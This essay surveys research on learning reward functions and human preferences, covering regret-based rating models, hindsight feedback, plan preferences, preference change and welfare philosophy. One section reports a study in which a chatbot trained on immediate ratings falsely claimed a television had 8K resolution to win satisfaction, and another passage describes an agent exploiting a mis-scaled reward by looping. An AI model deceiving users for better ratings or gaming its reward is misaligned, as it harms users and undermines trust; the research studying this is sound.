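*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for later work. A program tried out actions in video games and simulated robot bodies. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned from these choices to score each moment, and the program learned to behave in ways that scored highly. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept rating newer behaviour. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, even though a reward function for a backflip is hard to write down.

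The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The chance of each choice depends only on the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the judgements as a noisy reflection of hidden strengths. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

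To score a whole clip, they added up the rewards of its moments:

R(clip) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₖ, aₖ).

Researchers call this sum the partial return. Using it assumes that a comparison depends only on the reward received during the clip, not on what happens afterwards. The clips usually began in different situations, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledged makes comparisons harder to interpret, but their method still worked. With language models, the "clip" is usually a single answer.

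### Judging a clip by where it leads

Suppose a rater sees two clips of the student with an exam tomorrow. In one she studies, for a reward of −1, and in the other she rests, for a reward of 0. Both clips end before the exam. A rater who judges by partial return prefers the clip of her resting with a probability of 73 per cent. Few people who knew about the exam would prefer that clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They call this shortfall regret:

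regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

Q\*(s, a) is the action value of a if she acts as well as possible afterwards, and V\*(s) is the action value of the best available action. The two models of the rater are:

- partial return: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[R(B) − R(A)])
- regret: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[regret(A) − regret(B)]).

The action value of studying was 8 and that of resting was 0, so studying has a regret of 0 and resting has a regret of 8. The regret model predicts that the rater will almost always prefer the clip of her studying.

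Knox and colleagues use the example of a grid in which a walker loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two walkers start five steps from the goal, and each clip lasts two steps.

| | Walks towards the goal | Walks away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

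The partial returns are equal, so the older model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first walker. In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so a rater who judged by partial return would prefer the first.

The models also differ in how they account for luck. A rater who judges by partial return assesses a lottery ticket by what it paid out, while one who judges by regret assesses it by the odds when it was bought. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are trained and what the interface shows them.

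To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The workers then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

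Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The regret model gave people's actual choices an average probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the partial return model and 50 per cent for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69.) This is good evidence that people look beyond the clip, but neither model predicts individual judgements well. Unlike people who rate a chatbot's answers, the workers also knew the map and the reward for every move.

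The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model more often learned a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always learned one.

Training can also change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people to compare clips by either partial return or regret. Each kind of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the preference model they had been taught, but the rewards learned from those trained to use partial return worked comparatively poorly. The training also included the true reward function, which developers can't give to real raters because the developers are still trying to learn it.

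### When the algorithm mistakes a forecast for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is regret with a minus sign. For the student, it is 0 for studying and −8 for resting. Apart from a constant, these are the tastes of her short-sighted double, who studies for pleasure.

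Mistaking advantages for rewards may do no harm. In every situation, the best action has an advantage of exactly 0 and all others have a negative advantage. A program that maximises total advantage therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximises the true reward. It also learns faster, because each advantage already reflects the action's later consequences.

But an algorithm that learns from comparisons may get the zero point wrong. Adding the same amount to the score of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't determine that amount. In the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping away and back again then scores 1 in total, so a program can keep adding to its score by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal.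 If the scores are only 0.5 too high, the same loop scores −1, so the program heads for the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared a program that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the better program could be predicted from whether the best loop gained or lost reward. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, where nothing earns any reward, brought the zero point closer to its correct value but not all the way there.

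The result may also help explain why RLHF works well for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer, as if the conversation ended there (a discount factor of 0). Ignoring the rest of the conversation is unjustified if ratings measure only present reward, but if they measure advantage, picking the highest-scoring answer each time is the best long-term strategy, and developers can keep the same code.

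I find this explanation attractive but incomplete.

It requires raters who can foresee how a conversation will go, and, as with the cancelled exam, their scores hold only in the circumstances they had in mind.

### Regret in language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build regret into the training of language models. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. Their definition is

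regret = V\*(text so far) − Q^μ(text so far, next step),

where μ is the writer, usually another language model. Knox and colleagues assume that the best possible continuation follows each step, while Kim and colleagues use the continuation that this writer would produce. A perfect first line of a proof therefore has no regret on the first definition, but it has some on the second if the writer tends to get lost later.

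Their method, RePO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without training a separate reward model. RePO adds a term for how far the writer's later steps depart from the best ones. Kim and colleagues compared it with DPO and with KTO, a method that draws on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. These are some of their results for two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

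| Test | Model | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation, adjusted for length) | 1.7B | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 1.7B | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 4B | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7B | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4B | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |

RePO usually beat DPO, but KTO did about as well as RePO without using regret. The results therefore support RePO as a training method more than as an account of human judgement. The experiments also collected no new human ratings. The conversational comparisons were synthetic, the mathematical ones paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and language models judged the conversational tests.

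In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 of these pairs to the training data raised the smaller model's GSM8K score by 5 points with DPO but hardly changed it with RePO, which suggests that RePO already favours finished solutions. Kim and colleagues think human raters do too, but this experiment didn't test people.

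### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rater who looks ahead has to rely on a forecast, and the answer being rated can change that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing an interaction with a chatbot. Leaving out some detail, these are

- foresight value = Σₛ b(s) · U(s)
- hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · U(s).

U(s) is how well things turn out for the user if the world is in state s. The user assigns probability b(s) to that state after the conversation, while P(s) is its probability under a model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't change the hindsight value.

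In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, and the chatbot has the details of three options. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has one of −1. Buying a product with the feature has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had it, and the resolution of option B ($1,010) was unspecified. Buying C would score 1 and buying A would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

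If the customer is 95 per cent sure that B is suitable, B's foresight value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9. If B turns out to be unsuitable, its true utility is −1. A satisfaction rating given before delivery reflects the 0.9, so it rewards the false claim that B is suitable.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback given either straight after the conversation or after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. For one small model, Llama-2-7B, the results were:

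| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

In two other settings, chatbots helped users choose a restaurant or an online course, again from three options with hidden features. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in these settings too, while training on feedback given after the outcome improved true utility.

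In all this training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback instead of human raters. To check it against people, Liang and colleagues asked 30 participants to judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but the check covered only ten scenarios of one kind.

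They also tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, talked to one chatbot and decided what to buy. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought something could then return it. "Regret" here means wishing they had decided differently, as measured by returns, not the shortfall in Knox and colleagues' formula.

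| | Chatbot trained on feedback before the outcome | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because real people made the choices and gave the ratings. But they were shopping based on someone else's requirements, and the chatbots had been trained with simulated raters.

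### Can people tell which plan will help them?

The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' study often misled participants. People might forecast better when they can read two honest plans side by side. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had 126 users answer 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions through an interface called Planorama. For each question, language models wrote two step-by-step plans that did not reveal the answer. Users picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then received one of the two at random. They had a calculator for mathematics and a search tool for trivia.

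Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one. They estimated how helpful each plan was from users' speed and accuracy, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill. The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one only 52 per cent of the time in mathematics and 56 per cent in trivia. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the same pairs and chose the more helpful plan 59 per cent of the time in mathematics and 56 per cent in trivia.

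Measurement error may explain part of this poor result. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so some plans were probably mislabelled, which would pull any forecaster's score towards 50 per cent. A second comparison doesn't have this weakness. Because users received plans at random, Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they wanted with people who got the other one. The two groups rarely differed in speed or accuracy, so users' preferences did not reflect private knowledge of what suited them either.

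In one mathematics question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots per game, and users must calculate how many three-point shots she averages per game. One plan adds up the points for the whole season before dividing by the number of games. The other starts with 345/15 = 23 points per game, subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Most users preferred the first plan, but only 30 per cent of those who followed it answered correctly on their first try, while everyone who followed the second did. People discovered other problems, such as a search that led to the wrong page, only when they tried the plan.

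Users tended to prefer shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. The preference for shorter plans wasn't always a mistake, since shorter plans were more helpful in trivia. In mathematics, none of the features that Balepur and colleagues measured predicted which plans helped.

These users were explicitly judging the future, but did so badly. Knox and colleagues' van drivers also looked ahead, but they had learned the map and the rewards first. A rating can therefore be an honest forecast but a poor guide to what will help, especially when the rater has never tried the task.

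### Is hindsight a better judge?

Asking people afterwards, an obvious remedy, introduces its own biases, because people then rate their memory of the experience. That is how most of the men in the cold-water experiment came to choose more discomfort.

Raters who judge in hindsight can also reward luck. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who sees only what happened prefers the risky action after a win and the safe one after a loss, whatever the prize. Over many ratings, each action is preferred about half the time in both cases, so an algorithm can't learn from them whether the risk is worth taking. This hardly matters when the outcome is whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would matter for medical or financial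 advice. Showing raters a range of possible outcomes for each action would help, because they could then judge the decision instead of one result.

A rater may not learn what else was available, either. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain, although the true utility was only 770/950 = 0.81. To notice the problem, a rater would have to compare the purchase with the best alternative, as the regret model assumes people do.

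When the outcomes are simulated, the ratings also depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user. Their results give this some support. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the outcomes were simulated less accurately, by the small chatbot's own underlying model. But removing the incentive to deceive doesn't guarantee good advice. If a simulator wrongly predicted that cheap televisions never break, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

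The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two courses of action by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and rewards differ by at most 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. Even in the student example, a simulation that ended at bedtime would make studying look like a mistake.

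## Can a learner tell that a person's preferences have changed?

Developers often collect choices and ratings once and then use them for months. Suppose Nora has taken fruit from the trolley every Friday for a year, and a program now orders her snacks on the strength of that record. One Friday she takes chocolate. The program has at least four explanations to consider:

- Noise: she picked up the wrong thing, and will take fruit next week.
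- A new context: she skipped lunch, and will take chocolate whenever she skips lunch.
- Learning: she had assumed that the trolley's chocolate was stale, tried it, and found that it wasn't. She knows more, but her taste is the same.
- A lasting change: she has gone off fruit.

The taste shocks that complicated the economic experiments are new contexts that the observer can't see. Lasting changes in preferences have many causes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that personality shifts across adulthood and that acting on a preference can change it, mostly when the preference was initially weak or uncertain.

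One bar of chocolate fits all four explanations, but a run of choices can make some of them much less likely.

### Following a hidden preference

A common approach is to assume that a person is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own preferences, and occasionally switches between them. Suppose Nora takes fruit 90 per cent of the time in fruit mode and chocolate 90 per cent of the time in chocolate mode, and has a 5 per cent chance of switching modes from one Friday to the next. The program starts 99 per cent sure that she is in fruit mode, then updates in two steps.

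1. Before she chooses, it allows for a switch. The probability of chocolate mode becomes 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.
2. After she takes chocolate, it weighs each mode by how well it predicted the choice. The probability of chocolate mode becomes (0.059 × 0.9) / (0.059 × 0.9 + 0.941 × 0.1) = 0.36.

If she keeps taking chocolate, the program repeats both steps every week:

| Fridays in a row with chocolate | Probability of chocolate mode, if she switches 5% of the time | The same, if she switches 1% of the time |
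|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 15% |
| 2 | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | 97% | 94% |

If she goes back to fruit on the second Friday, the probability that she has switched falls from 36 per cent to 6 per cent, and the program treats the chocolate as noise. Later choices also affect how the program should interpret earlier ones. After three Fridays with chocolate, the probability that she had already switched on the first rises from 36 per cent to 89 per cent.

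The right-hand column shows how much the program's estimate depends on the assumed rate of switching, especially at the start. Other information can change that rate. If Nora mentions that her doctor has ended her low-sugar diet, the program might put the chance of a switch that week at 50 per cent, and a single bar of chocolate would then raise that to 90 per cent.

This method distinguishes noise from change quite well, but not a passing context from a lasting change. A hidden mode is mathematically the same as the state in a state-dependent utility function, except that nobody observes the mode. So "Nora's preferences switched" and "Nora has always preferred chocolate in this state" describe the same model. The practical difference is how long the mode lasts and what ends it.

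### Thirsty mice

Animals are a useful test because experimenters can control some of the conditions that change what the animals want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called SWIRL and applied it to recordings of ten mice whose water was restricted. The mice spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. One dead end supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds.

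SWIRL gives each hidden mode its own reward function. It has to work out the reward functions and the timing of the switches together, so it alternates between them:

1. It starts with a guess at the reward functions and the switching probabilities.
2. It uses the guess to calculate how probable each mode was at each moment of the recording.
3. It re-estimates each reward function, counting every move in proportion to the probability that the mouse was in that mode, and re-estimates the switching probabilities.
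4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In SWIRL, the chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is. A mouse near the water has probably just drunk and is likely to turn to something else, while a mouse far from it may be getting thirsty again. Location therefore serves as a proxy for the mouse's unmeasured thirst.

Ke and colleagues settled on three modes and named them based on the results: seeking water, going home and exploring. They had not given the method the location of the water or the entrance. Visits to the water consistently came near the end of stretches labelled water-seeking, which is good evidence that the method had found something real about the mice. In a simulation with known rewards, only the full version of SWIRL recovered them accurately.

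One of the inferred rewards looks less like a want. For a mouse already at the water in exploring mode, SWIRL inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving and only 0.4 for staying. Mice probably don't enjoy walking away from water. The supply was dry for up to 90 seconds after each drink, and SWIRL doesn't track time, so the effect of the delay had to show up in the reward function. Treating this reward as a preference would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of thinking that the student enjoyed studying.

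On a second dataset, of mice wandering in an empty arena, the predictions got worse when rewards depended on the previous step as well as the current one. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which blurred the timing. The recordings also included levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. These correlated moderately with the inferred rewards in two of the five modes (0.40 and 0.48) and more weakly in the other three. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't come from behaviour, but it is only suggestive.

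A newer method fits the maze data better. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network that reads everything the animal has done so far and estimates how likely each goal is. They then combine this estimate with the latest action:

P(goal k) = fₖ · πₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ fⱼ · πⱼ(a | s).

Here fₖ is the network's estimate for goal k, and πₖ(a | s) is the probability that an animal with that goal would take action *a* in state *s*. This has the same form as the second step of Nora's example. With three goals, the method gave the mice's actual moves an average probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for SWIRL and 42 per cent for a single fixed reward function. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.)

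Reading the whole history matters when a switch builds up slowly. Sheng and colleagues simulated a walker who heads for a goal and meets barriers. Each barrier raises the walker's chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. Their method did not receive the number of barriers as input, but its estimates followed that number closely.

Sheng and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of people steering a robot arm, and found four "intentions": approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. These phases are easy to recognise, but someone who reaches for a cup, grips it and puts it on a shelf wants the cup on the shelf throughout. Unless the observer recognises the plan, a switching model can therefore represent its steps as a series of different wants.

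Checking goodness of fit won't correct this error, because adding goals kept improving the predictions. For the robot arm, the average probability the model gave to the actual moves rose from 16 per cent with two goals to 44 per cent with six. Sheng and colleagues reported four goals because, with more, the segments became too short to interpret.

### When the goal stays the same

Behaviour can also change because someone is still learning. Suppose a mouse can get water from a left or a right spout, and updates its estimate of each spout's value after every visit:

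new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward − old estimate).

A mouse has learned to value the left water spout at 0.8 and the right one at 0.2. The experimenter then turns off the left spout. The mouse keeps going left for four visits, and its estimate for that spout falls from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.19. On the fifth visit it goes right. An observer who assumes the mouse wants the spouts themselves would conclude that its preference had reversed, although it wanted water all along.

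*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applied an earlier switching method to mice in a task where the better option changed from time to time. At the start of each new block, when the mice were doing badly, the estimated probability that they were in a mode labelled "exploitation" fell, and the probability that they were in one of two exploratory modes rose. This is a reasonable description of behaviour, but the label "intention" can mislead, because a mouse that samples both spouts may still want the same reward and be finding out how to get it.

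A mouse that is still learning changes its behavior after disappointing results and stops changing it once the results are good, while a mouse that had lost interest in water would stop visiting a spout that still worked. Distinguishing learning from a change in preferences therefore requires a record of what the mouse got as well as what it did. Ke and colleagues largely avoided the problem by assuming that their mice acted optimally, on the grounds that the animals had learned the route to the water within the first hour.

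Whether a person has learned something new or her tastes have changed affects how we should judge her old choices. If Nora has learned that the chocolate is good, she would have been better off taking it last year too, and a colleague with the same tastes should try it now. If her taste has changed, the fruit she chose last year was right for her at the time.

### Inferring what matters now

A model can let the importance of several goals shift gradually instead of using a few separate modes. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated agent that must decide which goals matter as its situation changes. In their simplest example, the agent is queuing for food and must balance its energy against the wrongness of pushing in. It keeps a range of plausible weights for the two, updates them from recent events, picks a promising set of weights and acts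 on it.

The agent completed the queuing task in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent for the best alternative. In a maze with sudden deadlines, hazards and energy shortages, it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, while agents with fixed or hand-written priorities almost never did. Shifting priorities can help an agent cope with a changing environment.

The method would need a different kind of evidence to infer another person's preferences, though. The agent infers its own weights, and before allowing for its starting assumptions, it treats them as

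likelihood of weights ω ∝ exp(β · ω · G),

where G lists the returns it expects on each goal and β sets how strongly they count. Suppose the expected returns are 3 for energy and 1 for fairness, and β is 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 2.6, and the reverse gives 1.4, so the first set is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely. The agent thus comes to care about whatever is going well. Cao and colleagues intend this, since they want to discourage it from caring about goals that are out of reach for now. But someone who is losing a legal case may care about it more than ever, and an observer who used this rule on her would conclude that she had stopped minding.

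### The same moral question, asked again

The clearest way to look for change in people's preferences is to ask them the same question more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks.

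On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Unstable people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the people who were least and most stable on both measures. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group for a model trained on each person's own answers, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's answers. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict the random part of people's answers. But for the unstable group, models trained on one session also did worse the further ahead they had to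 predict, in three of the four sessions tested. This is better evidence that preferences really changed.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random, because it was greater for people who found a pair difficult, weighed more factors or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because under the Bradley-Terry formula someone with fixed values also answers less consistently when the two options are close.

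Their measure of stability also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two people see the same pair ten times. One chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while the other alternates. Both score 50 per cent, although the first seems to have changed her mind once and the second may be guessing. A hidden-mode model could tell them apart. Pairs that came up twice in one session are especially useful, because few people change their moral outlook within about 20 minutes.

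Even if a learner knew the order of the answers, it couldn't tell why the first person changed. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered, and their earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which is true from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

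### Thirteen weeks of ratings

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and did ask for some explanations. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated how much they liked or valued 52 things, such as spicy food, crowds and taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect.

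Li and colleagues counted a marked change if at least two of those six ratings, but not all of them, moved by three points or more. By this standard, marked changes followed 17.5 per cent of the events that took place. The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum change in a rating | Share of events followed by changes |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
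| 4 points | 6.6% |

The study also lacks a comparison with fortnights in which nothing happened, so the 17.5 per cent includes ratings that would have changed anyway. Keswani and colleagues' participants changed some answers within two weeks without any event. Almost all of Li and colleagues' participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may have been more used to giving ratings than most people.

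Participants also forecast their own ratings up to 12 weeks ahead and explained some of the forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The paper doesn't report how accurate the forecasts were, but the released data would allow a direct test of projection bias.

### Do language models notice?

Li and colleagues used the rate and size of these changes to build a test for AI assistants. Language models generated six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 invented users. When a life event changes a user's preference, the user mentions the event but not the new preference. The assistant under test reads the history, which averages about 4,300 turns, and picks the most suitable of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

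Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 4,245 questions. Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, did best with 52.8 per cent. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models answered wrongly without the full history.

When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had spread their errors evenly. All 25 models favoured the outdated reply, but the rate was 38.2 per cent for conversations generated by OpenAI's o3 and about 25 per cent, the same as for evenly spread errors, for the other two sets. With a less strict selection of questions, the rate rose to 54.3 per cent. Models did nearly as badly when preferences had not changed, with average scores of 27.9 per cent on stable preferences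 and 25.1 per cent on changed ones. Most of their difficulty was therefore with inferring preferences in the first place.

A smaller test with two newer models isolates the problem of change better. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues removed everything except the relevant conversations, and then added one sentence in which the user states the new preference:

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
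|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Shortening the history didn't help, so the models weren't simply losing the evidence among thousands of turns. Stating the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox didn't affect Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so some of Argon's 11-point gain may not have come from stating the change.

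Search tools that retrieve only the most relevant turns lowered scores on changed preferences. One of them reduced Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. A user who talks about a fire at her restaurant doesn't mention how she likes to receive advice, so a search for her advice preferences is unlikely to retrieve what she said about the fire.

The models may not always have been wrong. In one example, a restaurant owner who has just been through a break-up responds well to gentle stories. Months later, after a fire and a campaign to save her neighbourhood, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for a boost. The reply marked correct is a three-step plan, because the generator recorded a change in her preferences. But she may always have liked stories when she was sad and plans when she had a deadline. Li and colleagues showed human annotators the old preference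 and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, and the majority picked the intended new preference in 87 per cent of them. This shows that people can usually guess the intended change, but not that real users change in this way.

Asking the user would often be easier than inferring a change in her preferences, though her answer may reflect the assistant's influence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

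## Should the earlier plan or the later want count?

Even perfect predictions of Nora's changing preferences would not determine which of them a caterer should serve. Suppose a program correctly predicts that she will order fruit every Monday and take chocolate instead on four Fridays out of five. That is all a caterer needs to know to avoid leftovers, but a caterer who wants to do what is best for Nora still has to choose between her orders and her swaps.

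*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) shows why economists could once avoid this question. Under one traditional principle, consumer sovereignty, whatever a person chooses in a context is best for her in that context. Under another, what is best for her doesn't depend on the context. The two principles conflict only when her choices vary with the context. Under consumer sovereignty, fruit is the better Friday snack for Nora when she orders and chocolate is better when the trolley arrives, but the other principle allows only one ranking.

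"Context" here means anything that affects Nora's choice but that the observer considers irrelevant to her welfare. The position of the snacks on the trolley is probably context. Hunger may not be, since it changes how much a snack benefits her. So the observer has judged what matters to her welfare before comparing any of her choices.

### What would she want if she knew everything?

The economist John Harsanyi was willing to overrule both of Nora's choices. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the preferences a person's behaviour shows from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a suitable state of mind for choosing. By this definition, Sam, who ate the wasabi, truly preferred to leave it. If Nora took chocolate because she wrongly thought the fruit had run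 out, she truly preferred fruit.

A fully informed person can want strange things, though. Thoma (2020) points out in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that if she already knew everything anyone had published, she might no longer want to read or learn. That doesn't show whether reading is good for her now, when she lacks that knowledge.

Harsanyi's defenders can keep the person's basic aims fixed and correct only her reasoning about how to achieve them. The informed Nora then advises the actual Nora instead of replacing her. This repair works for the reading example, but it helps a caterer only if careful reasoning from Nora's aims leads to one answer.

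### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that it does. They imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

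SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If no principle of reasoning determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever catches his eye without making a mistake. He could also adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but he would have to make it up, and it would be odd to call it Joe's true preference.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who "correct" inconsistent choices assume a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent forms its preferences. The paper cites an experiment in which students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The way the experimenters put the question clearly affected the price,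 but this doesn't show which price was wrong.

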